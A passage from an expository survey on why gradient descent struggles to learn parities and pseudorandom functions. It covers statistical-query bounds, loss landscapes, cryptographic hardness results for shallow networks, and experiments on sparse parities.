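The bound from Singhal and colleagues on learning parities over k of n bits shows how quickly precision weakens these results. They analyse a form of SGD that updates one weight at a time. For each example in a fresh batch, the learner receives that weight's gradient, rounded to b bits (b now stands for bits and not for batch size). If the method finds every possible secret reliably, with an error rate of at most a quarter, the total number of examples must be at least on the order of

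√N / 2^b,

where N is again the number of possible secrets. For 10-bit secrets among 100 bits, √N is about 4 million. Leaving out the unspecified constant, the bound is

| Bits per gradient value | Examples needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 0 (the formula's starting value) | 4 million |
| 8 | 16,000 |
| 16 | 63 |

Any learner needs about 44 examples to tell that many secrets apart, since each label provides at most one bit. The theorem adds almost nothing to this counting bound at 16 bits of precision, and nothing at 32 bits. It is more informative for larger secrets. For 50-bit secrets among 100 bits, the theorem's bound is about 5 billion examples at 16 bits of precision and 74,000 at 32 bits.

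The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary SGD, in which each example changes all the weights at once, so a network with a million weights receives a million rounded numbers from each example instead of one. An argument that has to hold for every network, including ones with elimination built in, therefore can't rule out that ordinary SGD learns 10-bit parities from 63 examples, but none of this suggests that it does.

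### What ordinary networks can do

Proofs about ordinary networks have to use some property of how training normally starts. The most useful one is that the starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for every input position.

Suppose the secret is the first 50 of 100 bits, and training starts from independent random weights drawn from the same distribution. If we shuffle the input positions and shuffle their weights in the same way, the network computes what it did before, and the shuffled weights were as likely to be drawn as the original ones. Training therefore has the same chance of success on the first 50 bits as on any other set of 50. If noisy gradient descent could learn one of these roughly 10^29 sets, it could learn them all, which would contradict the lower bound for the class.

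Abbe and Boix-Adserà developed this argument in 2022. It needs many sets of the same size, so it works for parities of 50 bits out of 100 but not for the parity of all 100, because there is only one set of that size. Experiments show no sign that the full parity is any easier to learn. Shoshani and Shamir tried to explain this in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025).

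Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each with its own input weights, constant and output weight. To simplify the analysis, they use the linear loss, which is minus the average of the network's output N(x) times the correct label. A network that always outputs 0 has a loss of 0, and one that computes the parity exactly has a loss of −1. Training starts from Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, follows the population gradient, and adds Gaussian noise of the same size at each step.

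For a secret set S of |S| bits, with d input bits, n neurons and T steps, the theorem requires that d is at least 30 and that

|S| ≥ 72·ln(6ndσ) and |S| ≥ 72·ln(5ndσ²(T + 1)).

With step size η, the loss after T steps is then within e^(−|S|/18) of zero, except with probability at most (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−|S|/18). This holds for any particular set S that is large enough, including the set of all input bits.

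The main part of the proof concerns a single neuron. A ReLU neuron is on when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and its gradient depends on how strongly whether the neuron is on correlates with the parity. If all the weights are equal, this correlation can be as large as about 1/√|S|. Shoshani and Shamir show that with random Gaussian weights and a threshold of zero, the average squared correlation is less than 6e^(−|S|/4). For a parity of 100 bits, the typical correlation is therefore below 0.00001.

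To prove this, they write the squared correlation as an average over two independent inputs, x and y, and take the average over the neuron's weights first. This leaves the probability that a random vote comes out positive on both inputs, which depends only on the angle between them. They expand this probability in powers of x·y, the sum of the products x_i·y_i. A power lower than |S| can't involve every secret bit, so its average against the parity is zero. The remaining powers together contribute an exponentially small amount.

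The gradient is still large for some weights, such as equal weights on exactly the secret bits, and training might in principle drift towards them. Shoshani and Shamir rule this out by comparing training with an altered process in which every very small gradient is replaced by zero. The added noise makes the two processes nearly impossible to tell apart. The altered process is a random walk until it reaches a region with large gradients, which it almost never does in the available number of steps. Training therefore ends with an essentially random network.

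The theorem's constants make it useless at the sizes people usually test. With 100 neurons, 100 input bits and σ = 1, the first condition alone requires a secret of about 792 bits, nearly eight times as many as the input has. A smaller σ relaxes this condition, but for a 100-bit parity the upper bound on the probability of an exception still exceeds one after about 250 steps. With 1,700 input bits, 1,700 neurons and 1,000 steps, the theorem does apply to the full parity, and it guarantees that the loss stays within about 10^−41 of zero. The theorem therefore describes how the difficulty grows, but experiments are needed to find where it starts.

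The proof also relies on the weights staying spread evenly in all directions. With squared loss, interactions between neurons can destroy this symmetry, so Shoshani and Shamir extend the result to that loss only for a network with a single neuron. They leave open the cases of one-hidden-layer networks with squared loss and SGD on real batches, and conjecture that learning parities is hard for a very broad class of architectures. The starting distribution also matters, because networks with a specially shaped activation function and whole-number starting weights can make some progress on parities.

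Earlier work nearly always added artificial noise to the gradients. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) analysed plain SGD without this noise, using one new example per step. Their inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and the target is sin(u·x) for a hidden vector u of length √d. This target is a continuous relative of parity, because a parity on inputs of +1 and −1 can also be written as the sine of a sum of bits. The network has two layers and again uses a loss based on correlation. They prove that for large enough d and a learning rate of at most 1/d, the loss almost certainly stays exponentially close to its starting value for at least e^(d^(1/3)) steps, where closeness is measured relative to the size of the network's outputs.

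The proof tracks the direction of each neuron's input weights. Each SGD step adds a multiple of the current example to these weights. In high dimensions, a random example is nearly orthogonal to u, so the weights drift in no particular direction and their alignment with u stays around 1/√d. At this alignment the population gradient is exponentially small, so it has almost no effect on where the weights move. The proof requires that rare, unusually large gradients not dominate the updates, which Barzilai and Shamir prove for these two-layer networks. The condition appears to fail in the machine that runs Gaussian elimination, where the gradients of some neurons vanish at certain times.

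The guaranteed number of steps grows slowly at first. The formula gives about 100 steps for 100 dimensions, 22,000 for 1,000 and 2 billion for 10,000. The theorem holds only when the dimension d is large enough, and it gives no threshold. It also doesn't cover parities on bits. But it shows that plain SGD can fail on a problem of this type even without artificial noise.

Barzilai and Shamir also warn that statistical-query bounds can make a problem look harder for SGD than it is. In one of their examples, the label is a copy of one of d input bits. If each query returns a whole vector, the framework implies that the number of examples must grow as a power of d. Yet SGD on a simple network can find the right bit with a number of examples that grows only as log d, because each example tests all d candidates at once and a wrong bit soon disagrees with the label. The vector bound is too pessimistic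 because it allows errors to be concentrated in the coordinates where they most hinder learning, while real sampling errors are spread across all the coordinates.

### Bumps or flat ground

The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each position is a setting of the weights. One informal conjecture about pseudorandom functions is that this landscape is extremely bumpy near a solution. Gradient descent would then get stuck in local minima, where every small step increases the loss, or wander for an exponentially long time.

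For parities, the formulas suggest a much flatter landscape. With the squared loss, the height at a given setting of the weights is

½·(average of N(x)²) + ½ − correlation of N with the secret parity.

Only the last term depends on the secret, and at any one position it is tiny for all but a few secrets. The landscapes for different parities are therefore nearly identical almost everywhere. Each landscape has a low point where the network computes the corresponding parity, but the slope at most positions doesn't indicate where that point is.

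Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, prove that a loss landscape can be free of traps, in a precise sense, even when some targets are hard to learn. They study tree tensor networks, in which inputs enter at the bottom of a tree and each node combines the vectors it receives from below. Each node's output is linear in each of those vectors separately, just as x·y is linear in x and in y. If the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the two values of a bit, a node can act as any two-input logic gate, so a tree of XOR gates can compute parity. For 64 bits, the tree has 63 gates, and the bottom 32 each read two input bits.

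Furman and colleagues' main theorem concerns the population squared loss for any target the network can represent exactly, including parity. A setting of the weights is minimum-norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. They prove that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum, with a loss of zero. If training starts at a minimum-norm setting and takes infinitely small steps, the weights stay minimum-norm. From any setting with nonzero loss, whether or not it is minimum-norm, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never increases.

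Training can still be slow near a saddle point, where the slope is zero but some direction eventually leads down. At an ordinary saddle, the loss falls with the square of the distance moved, so a move of 0.1 might lower it by something like 0.01. For parity, Furman and colleagues examine the point where every entry of every node is ½. There the network gives 0 and 1 equal weight whatever the input, so it is just guessing. They prove that this point is a saddle of order at least n/2, which means that nearby the loss can fall by no more than

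C·(distance)^(n/2 + 1)

for some constant C. For 64 bits the exponent is 33, so a move of 0.1 lowers the loss by at most C × 10^−33.

The loss is this flat because parity depends on every bit. If even one bottom gate doesn't use its two bits, the output can't depend on them and has no correlation with the full parity. All 32 bottom gates have to change before the loss improves at all, and the improvement is then a product of at least 32 small changes. A path to lower loss exists, but its first part is far too shallow for gradient descent to detect with limited precision.

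Furman and colleagues don't prove that training from a typical start comes close to this saddle, or that it would stay there for an exponentially long time. They also show that their theorem can fail when its assumptions change, and other researchers have found bad local minima in some ordinary neural networks. So traps aren't necessary for a function to be hard to learn, but they may still contribute to the difficulty in the networks that engineers train. The conjecture about pseudorandom functions also remains open, because we can't infer from the flat landscape around parity what the landscape is like around a function without parity's regular structure.

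## Pseudorandom functions and hardness for every efficient learner

Training can't learn a pseudorandom function (PRF), because an efficient learner would itself be a test that breaks the PRF. This argument doesn't require knowing what the loss landscape looks like, but unlike the bounds for parities, it depends on the unproved assumption that PRFs exist.

### The distinguishing game

*Pseudorandom Functions*, by Bogdanov and Rosen, quotes Alan Turing on a small program he wrote for a Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its replies to new numbers. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 paper *How to Construct Random Functions* precisely defined functions that meet this kind of challenge.

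The definition uses a game. A family of functions has one member F_s for each key s of n bits, and everyone knows the family. A referee either picks a random key and puts F_s in a sealed box, or puts in a truly random function R, whose output on each input is an independent coin toss. A program called the distinguisher sends inputs to the box, sees the outputs and can use them to choose further inputs. At the end it either accepts or rejects. Its advantage is

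| Pr[it accepts when the box holds F_s] − Pr[it accepts when the box holds R] |.

A program that ignores the outputs has an advantage of 0, and one that always tells the two cases apart has an advantage of 1. The family is (t, ε)-pseudorandom if no distinguisher with at most t logic gates has an advantage above ε. In the usual theoretical definition, t can be any polynomial in n, and the advantage must shrink faster than one over any polynomial. If the definition covers only distinguishers that see random inputs and can't choose their own, the family is called a weak PRF. This setting is closer to ordinary training.

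The limit on the distinguisher's size is essential. A 128-bit key allows only 2^128 functions, a tiny fraction of all the functions on 128-bit inputs. With unlimited time, a distinguisher could try every key and check whether any of them produces the observed outputs.

### Building a PRF from a tree

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali also showed how to build a PRF from a simpler object, a pseudorandom generator. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function G that stretches a random string into a longer one, which no efficient test can tell from random. Suppose G turns 128 bits into 256, and let G₀ and G₁ be the two halves of its output.

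The key s sits at the root of a binary tree. Its left child has the value G₀(s) and its right child G₁(s), and every node below gets its value from its parent in the same way. The input bits give a path down the tree, where 0 means left and 1 means right. For the input 010, the output is

F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

With 128-bit inputs the tree has about 3 × 10^38 leaves, but a computer needs only 128 calls to G to reach any one of them. To get a one-bit label, we can keep the first bit of the leaf.

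This construction is secure if G is, because any distinguisher against F_s gives a test against G. Suppose a distinguisher makes q queries on k-bit inputs and has advantage δ, and suppose we replace the values in the tree with truly random strings, one level at a time from the top. The distinguisher queries F_s at the start and a random function after k replacements, so at least one replacement must change its chance of accepting by δ/k or more. The queries reach at most q nodes in the row above that level, so we can split this replacement into at most q smaller ones, each of which swaps a single output of G for a random string. At least one of these swaps changes the chance of accepting by δ/(kq) or more, which gives the test against G. With 128-bit inputs and a million queries, an advantage of 1% against the function becomes about 8 × 10^−11 against the generator, so G has to be secure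 to that level.

Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby later showed how to make a pseudorandom generator from any one-way function. Conversely, given a PRF, the function that maps a key to the PRF's outputs on a fixed list of inputs is one-way. PRFs therefore exist if and only if one-way functions do.

### From a learner to a distinguisher

Suppose a training procedure takes 100,000 random examples from a PRF and produces a network that labels new inputs correctly 60% of the time. A distinguisher could use this procedure to tell the PRF from a truly random function.

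1. Send 100,000 random inputs to the box and record the outputs.
2. Run the training procedure on these pairs.
3. Send 1,000 new random inputs to the box and count how many outputs the network predicts correctly.
4. Accept if the count is above 550.

If the box holds F_s, the network scores about 600, with a standard deviation of about 15. If it holds R, the output on each new input is a fair coin toss independent of the training examples, so the network scores about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16. With 128-bit inputs, the chance that a test input also appeared in training is negligible. The threshold is more than three standard deviations from both averages, so the distinguisher is wrong less than once in 1,000 games, whichever function the box holds. It therefore breaks the PRF, which means that no such training procedure exists if the PRF is secure.

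The same argument rules out learners that are only slightly better than guessing. A network with 51% accuracy would get about 51,000 of 100,000 test inputs right, whereas on a random function it would get about 50,000, with a standard deviation of 158. Detecting an accuracy of 1/2 + γ takes around 10/γ² test inputs. A procedure that reached 60% accuracy for only one key in a hundred would still give the distinguisher an advantage of nearly 1%, far more than a secure PRF allows.

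The distinguisher only runs the training procedure and tests the result, so the procedure's inner workings don't matter. The procedure could use any optimizer, numerical precision and starting weights, try thousands of architectures, choose its own inputs, or have a language model propose programs, as in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues. Abbe and Sandon's specially initialized network can imitate any efficient learner, but no efficient learner for PRFs exists. The procedure can't predict new outputs noticeably better than chance as long as its total work grows polynomially with the length of the key and its only information about the key comes from the labelled examples, though it may still memorize those examples.

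As with parities, no single function is hard for every learner, since a learner could have the right key written into it. The result applies to a key chosen at random and kept secret.

### What a fixed key size leaves open

"Polynomial time" describes how running time grows as keys get longer, so it implies nothing about any particular key length. Like a parity, a PRF can be identified from a few examples if time doesn't matter. If a wrong key matches each label half the time, about 150 labels are enough to rule out every wrong 128-bit key. But a machine that tested 10^18 keys a second would need about 10 trillion years to try all 2^128. With a 40-bit key, a machine testing a billion keys a second would finish in 18 minutes. Gradient descent doesn't search through keys, however, so it might well fail on the 40-bit version too.

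For a fixed size, the useful statement gives explicit values for t and ε. If nobody can tell a particular cipher from random in 2^100 steps, then no training run can learn to predict it when the run and the small amount of work added by the test together take fewer steps than that. A training run of 10^27 operations is about 2^90 steps. Even if each operation could test a whole key, the run would cover only about three in every trillion 128-bit keys. Our confidence that a given cipher meets such a standard comes from years of failed attacks on it, and the general theory can't replace this evidence.

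### How parities and PRFs differ

Parities and PRFs are both short to describe and hard for gradient descent, but they are hard for different reasons.

| | Parity on 100 bits | PRF with a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to determine the secret | about 110 | about 150 |
| Unproven assumption | none | one-way functions exist |
| Learners that fail | those that use only averages | all efficient learners |
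| Effect of unlimited computing time | doesn't help a learner that uses only averages | lets a learner find the key |
| Effect of seeing individual examples | Gaussian elimination finds the secret | doesn't help |
| Effect of choosing the inputs | 100 queries reveal the secret | doesn't help |

A learner that can choose its inputs can easily learn a parity. If only the seventh input bit is 1, the label is 1 exactly when the seventh bit belongs to the secret set. The learner can also easily tell a parity from a random function by checking whether the label of x + y (added bit by bit, modulo 2) is the sum of the labels of x and y, modulo 2. A random function passes each check with probability 1/2, so it passes 20 checks with probability about one in a million.

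Unlike the parity bound, which limits the number of queries a learner makes, PRF security limits its running time, so it covers all efficient learners, including statistical-query learners, however they use examples.

For the search argument, parity results and PRF results therefore need different checks. The parity bound may no longer apply to SGD with small batches, fine precision or special starting weights. None of these helps SGD learn a PRF, so someone who relies on PRFs can ignore those details of training but has to accept the cryptographic assumption.

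### Shallow circuits that hide a secret

A neural network with a fixed number of layers can compute a PRF. PRFs would matter less for neural networks if only enormous or very deep ones could compute them.

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) reached a closely related result by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, so an eavesdropper can produce as many pairs of encrypted and original messages as they like. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. A short private key is enough to compute that function, but if the eavesdropper could learn the function from examples, the encryption would be useless.

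A toy version of RSA, a widely used encryption system, shows how simple the function can be. The public numbers are 33 and 7, and the private exponent is 3. The message 4 is encrypted as 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. To decrypt it, the owner of the private key computes 16^3 modulo 33 and gets 4 back. Kearns and Valiant make this calculation shallower by including repeated squares in the input. In this example they are 16, 25 and 31, the remainders of 16, 16² and 16⁴. Since 3 = 1 + 2, the owner only has to multiply the first two, and 16 × 25 = 400 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. The learner is given 16, 25 and 31, with one bit of the message as the label. Anyone can calculate the squares, so including them reveals nothing extra. As in a parity, the secret is a subset of positions, but the function multiplies large numbers instead of adding bits.

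Threshold circuits can do this multiplication in a fixed number of layers, however long the numbers are. Their gates are simple neurons that output 1 if a weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient algorithm that could learn to predict the outputs of all such circuits of polynomial size, even slightly better than chance, would break RSA. This holds whatever kind of program the learner uses to make its predictions.

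They also proved a result about short descriptions. Suppose an efficient algorithm receives a data set S that some shallow threshold circuit fits, and always finds a rule h that fits it too, with length

|h| ≤ (length of the shortest rule)^α · |S|^β

for some fixed α ≥ 1 and β < 1. That algorithm would also break RSA. The requirement is very loose. With α = 2 and β = ½, a data set of 10^16 bits and a shortest rule of 1,000 bits, h could have 10^14 bits, or 1% of the size of the data. The proof uses a theorem by Blumer and colleagues from 1987, according to which a rule that fits the data and is much shorter than the data usually predicts new examples well. So no efficient training procedure can find even moderately short descriptions for every data set that has a very short one, if RSA is secure. It could still do so for most data sets that people care about.

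In Kearns and Valiant's construction the inputs are encrypted messages, whereas PRFs make the problem hard on uniformly random inputs. Naor and Reingold designed a PRF whose key is a list of numbers a₀, a₁, …, a_k. The function multiplies a₀ by the numbers from a₁ to a_k that the input bits select, then raises a public number g to that product in modular arithmetic. Bogdanov and Rosen explain that threshold circuits can also compute this function in a fixed number of layers. Its security depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption that someone who sees g^a and g^b can't tell g^(ab) from a random power of g. A large quantum computer could break this assumption.

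Qian (2026), in *Information Loss Is All You Need*, gives a version based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The function takes a matrix as input and multiplies it by a secret vector modulo a prime q. It then mixes the results in a fixed way, divides by q, rounds down and adds up the rounded numbers modulo q. Without the rounding, a learner could recover the secret with linear algebra, just as Gaussian elimination recovers a parity. The rounding hides the exact linear relations, as label noise does for parities, but it adds no random errors to the labels. Qian proves that the function is a weak PRF, even against quantum computers, if certain problems about short vectors in lattices are hard for quantum computers in the worst case. Threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers can compute this function too.

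The construction's size is technically polynomial, but for a secret of 98 numbers, Qian's formulas give an input matrix with more than 10^324 rows. Nobody could build a network that computes the construction at that size, so it shows only how the difficulty grows in theory.

### Shallow ReLU networks

Engineers usually train networks with ReLU or similar functions rather than on-off gates, and often on continuous inputs. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, found a way to transfer hardness from random bits to Gaussian inputs. Their method replaces each bit with a random Gaussian number whose sign encodes it. A ReLU network can approximate the sign of a number, but its output changes continuously, so it makes mistakes near zero. The new target therefore has the form

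ReLU(f(approximate signs of z) − penalty(z)),

where f is the hard function on bits, z is the Gaussian input, and the penalty is large enough to make the output zero when the approximation fails. Given an example of f, a learner can draw a matching z and calculate the new label without knowing the secret. An efficient learner for the Gaussian problem would therefore solve the original one.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, by Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, does this conversion with one fewer layer. It applies the conversion to parities, which gives an unconditional bound for statistical-query learners, and to learning with rounding (LWR). In LWR, the learner has to predict a weighted sum with secret weights, taken modulo q and rounded to a coarser scale. The table lists the main results for ReLU networks with noise-free labels.

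| Hidden layers | Inputs | Learners that fail | Assumption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Gaussian | all efficient | local pseudorandom generators | Daniely and Vardi |
| 2 | Gaussian | efficient statistical-query | none | Chen and colleagues |
| 2 | Gaussian | all efficient | LWR | Chen and colleagues |
| 1 | random bits | all efficient | LWR | Chen and colleagues |
| 2 | uniform grid | all efficient, including quantum | worst-case lattice problems | Qian |
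| a fixed number | Gaussian, plus any the learner chooses | all efficient | DDH or a lattice assumption | Chen and colleagues |

A local pseudorandom generator is one in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. For two hidden layers and Gaussian inputs, the theorems rule out learning to an error that shrinks as a power of the dimension, so a learner might still manage a rough fit. Qian's result rules out reaching an average squared error of 0.01, where always guessing the middle of the range gives about 0.08. Nobody knows whether every network with one hidden layer is efficiently learnable from Gaussian examples, and the known algorithms need extra conditions on the weights.

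All these theorems concern the hardest networks of a given shape, whose weights contain a cryptographic secret. They don't show that a typical network with two hidden layers is hard to learn.

### A single neuron, applied repeatedly

The results for shallow networks depend on specific problems, such as RSA or LWR, being hard. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, October 2026) shows that the existence of one-way functions is enough if the network can run for many steps. The network is a single threshold neuron that works autoregressively, like a language model. It repeatedly reads a string of bits and adds its output to the end, and the last bit is its answer.

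The neuron can simulate any circuit by computing one gate at a time. But it has only one set of weights, and each weight applies to a fixed distance back in the string, so two connections that span the same distance have to share a weight. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing out the gates. For example, four gates could produce their values at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7. The six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so every possible connection gets its own weight. A fixed recoding of the input, which doesn't depend on the circuit, does the same for connections from the input bits.

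The new method imitates a circuit with s gates in on the order of s² steps, while an earlier construction by Joshi and colleagues needed around s^L steps for a circuit with L layers. For 100 gates in 10 layers, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of 10^20. The earlier method was practical only for circuits with few layers, so its hardness result needed a stronger assumption about those circuits. The new method can imitate the circuit for any PRF, including a tree built from an arbitrary one-way function. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all such neurons from inputs and final answers alone, although learning is efficient when the examples include every intermediate bit. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) prove a similar contrast for neurons with random outputs, assuming that noisy parities are hard to learn.

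### How secure the assumptions are

A proof that PRFs exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Finding a key that explains a set of outputs is an NP problem, because anyone can check a proposed key quickly. If P equalled NP, a distinguisher could search for such a key efficiently and break every PRF. Hardness theorems about all efficient learners will therefore depend on unproven assumptions for the foreseeable future.

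The existence of one-way functions is the safest of these assumptions, since almost all of cryptography depends on it and a single secure example would make it true. The results for shallow networks rest on riskier assumptions, because each depends on a particular problem or type of generator. Lattice problems, for example, may resist quantum computers, but the theoretical attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 was on a lattice system. Even an attack too large for anyone to run can refute an assumption about polynomial time, if its running time grows slowly enough with the size of the problem.

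AI systems also found weaknesses in other schemes in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard. In a joint statement in December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. These discoveries are a reason to trust individual schemes less, and any learning result that relies on a broken scheme would lose its support. But one-way functions would still exist if even one candidate remained secure.

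## Sparse parities: what gradient descent does find, and at what cost

The lower bounds for parities are weak when the secret set is small. With three secret bits among 100, for example, a few hundred thousand examples are enough to measure the signal in the gradient. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary training can use such a signal.

### Ordinary networks learn small parities

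Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of k out of n bits, with k = 2, 3 or 4 and n = 10, 20 or 30, using fresh random examples at every step. They tried 15 network designs. Some had a layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, some had a single neuron with a zigzag or wave-shaped activation function, and one multiplied k weighted sums together. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. A small transformer also learned these parities, but it needed a different optimizer and batches of at least 16.

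Nothing in these networks favored functions of only a few bits. There are about a billion subsets of 30 bits but only 27,405 subsets of size four, and the training times were in line with the smaller number. On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. For larger n, the exponent increased if the learning rate stayed fixed, so the formula underestimates the number of steps for big inputs.

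A network with 100 neurons also learned a parity over 3 of 50 bits even when 49% of the labels were wrong. Gaussian elimination fails at that noise level, so the network can't have been running a version of it.

### Where the signal comes from

A neuron doesn't start out computing a parity, so it can correlate slightly with many parities at once, even though a parity over a nearly correct set of bits predicts no better than chance.

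Take one ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, and write the input bits as +1 and −1. The neuron is on when most of the bits are +1, so whether it is on amounts to a majority vote. With the linear loss, the gradient for the weight on bit x_i is minus the average of y·x_i over all inputs, counting only those where the neuron is on. (Here y is the label, the product of the secret bits.)

If x_i is one of the secret bits, it appears twice in y·x_i and cancels, which leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If it isn't, y·x_i is a parity of k + 1 bits. The gradient therefore measures how strongly the majority vote correlates with the smaller parity for a secret bit and with the larger parity for a non-secret bit. The vote changes slowly as bits flip, so it correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. Barak and colleagues use an exact formula for these correlations, which makes the gradient on a secret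 bit (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as on a non-secret bit when n is odd and k is even.

For k = 4 and n = 51, the ratio is 47/3, or about 16, so the four largest entries of the population gradient correspond to the secret bits. These entries are hard to measure because all the entries shrink quickly as k grows. The table gives their sizes for 51 input bits, and the number of examples needed to make the gap between the entries for secret bits and those for other bits six times the typical sampling error.

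| Secret bits (k) | Candidate sets | Gradient on secret bits | Gradient on other bits | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,275 | 0.056 | 0.0011 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 249,900 | 0.0011 | 0.00007 | 16 million |
| 6 | 18 million | 0.00007 | 0.000008 | 4 billion |
| 8 | 640 million | 0.000008 | 0.0000013 | 390 billion |
| 10 | 13 billion | 0.0000013 | 0.0000003 | 17 trillion |

A different neuron couldn't make the signal much stronger for every parity. There are 20,825 parities over three of 51 bits, and by Parseval's identity no function with values +1 and −1 can have a correlation above 0.0069 with every one of them. The majority vote's correlation with each is 0.0023, a third of that limit.

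For odd k, this neuron gives no signal. The relevant parities are over k − 1 and k + 1 bits, both even numbers. Flipping every input bit reverses the majority vote but leaves these parities unchanged, so their correlation with the vote is zero. Adding a constant to the neuron fixes this. With 50 input bits, three of them secret, there are 19,600 candidate sets. If the neuron is on only when the bits add up to at least 8, the gradient is about 0.005 on secret bits and 0.0002 on the others, and roughly 260,000 examples are enough to tell them apart.

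After finding the secret bits, the network must still compute their parity, which one ReLU neuron can't do. Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network can learn to compute it when k is even. The network's starting weights are random signs, and about one neuron in 2^k has the right signs on the secret bits, so the network needs somewhat more than 2^k neurons, however large n is. The proof requires batches of more than n^k examples, and a single step on a batch that large is enough to reveal the secret bits. The proof doesn't explain why batches of one example worked in the experiments.

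### The plateau

In most of the experiments, the loss and accuracy barely changed for a long time and then improved abruptly. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the explanation that SGD, in their phrase, "stumbles in the dark" until it finds the secret set by chance.

If SGD were searching at random, some runs should finish almost at once, because a random search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, but none of a million runs did. Training time also depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly at all on the examples drawn during training. A random search should finish much sooner in a network with a thousand times as many neurons, but beyond a modest width, adding neurons barely sped up training, if at all, even in networks with three million.

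The weights move steadily during the plateau. Suppose a neuron sees one example per step and its gradient stays about the same. The weight on a secret bit then drifts in proportion to the number of steps t, while random variation between examples moves every weight in proportion to √t. With four secret bits among 51, the drift catches up with the random movement after about 380,000 steps. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance rose visibly faster than it would in training on random labels, even while the loss was flat. Someone who could see the weights could therefore tell that the network was learning something before its accuracy improved.

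Why does steady movement produce a sudden jump in accuracy? Barak and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own block of inputs with one secret bit in it. The population gradient for a secret bit's weight is the product of the other secret weights, up to sign, and for every other weight it is zero. If all the weights start at 1 and k is 4, each secret weight v grows at the rate v³, which gives

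v = 1/√(1 − 2t).

The weight v grows slowly at first and then goes to infinity at t = ½. If each block has 100 bits, the 99 irrelevant ones typically shift the block's sum by about 10 in either direction, so a weight of 2 or 3 on the secret bit makes almost no difference to the sign. Accuracy passes 51% when v reaches 5, after 96% of the training time, and is about 92% when v reaches 20, after 99.75%. The full parity has a similar multiplicative structure, which also makes the saddle that Furman and colleagues studied so flat.

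With large batches, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau, in very wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the k-th power.

### Width, data and luck

Barak and colleagues' proof uses about n^(k+1) examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1). For four secret bits among 100, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a million examples instead of ten billion. Each example gives each neuron one gradient value per input bit, so each neuron receives about n^k values in total, which matches the statistical-query lower bound.

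The method, sign SGD, moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction its gradient indicates and ignores gradients below a threshold. The neurons raise their input to the k-th power, which makes the population gradient on every irrelevant bit exactly zero. The threshold removes most of the sampling noise, and steadily shrinking all the weights removes their random starting values. The network is less ordinary than it looks, because choosing its activation function requires knowing k in advance.

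If examples are scarce, a larger network can partly make up for them. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, wrote the statistical-query bound as a trade between four resources. Apart from logarithmic factors, training can find every secret set only if

weights × steps × examples per gradient > ½ × candidate sets × chance of success.

A 1% chance of success therefore requires a hundred times less of the other resources. The bound is quite permissive. For 10 secret bits among 100, the right-hand side is at most 9 trillion, and a network with a million weights exceeds that in 10,000 steps of 1,000 examples each.

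Edelman and colleagues also proved that a wider network can learn from fewer examples if its neurons start with only a few non-zero weights. Suppose four of 51 input bits are secret, and each neuron starts with non-zero weights on 11 input bits chosen at random. About one neuron in 760 has non-zero weights on all four secret bits, so a wide network is likely to contain a few such neurons. For each of them, the problem has only 11 input bits, so the gap in its gradient is seven times as large, and about 300,000 examples are enough instead of 16 million.

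They then did about 200,000 training runs on fixed sets of 100 to a million examples, using networks of up to 100,000 neurons. Wider networks succeeded more often and needed fewer examples and fewer steps. Barak and colleagues found instead that extra width soon stops reducing the number of steps, but their networks saw new examples at every step. Width presumably helps more when examples are limited and reused, because a wider network is more likely to contain a neuron that needs few of them.

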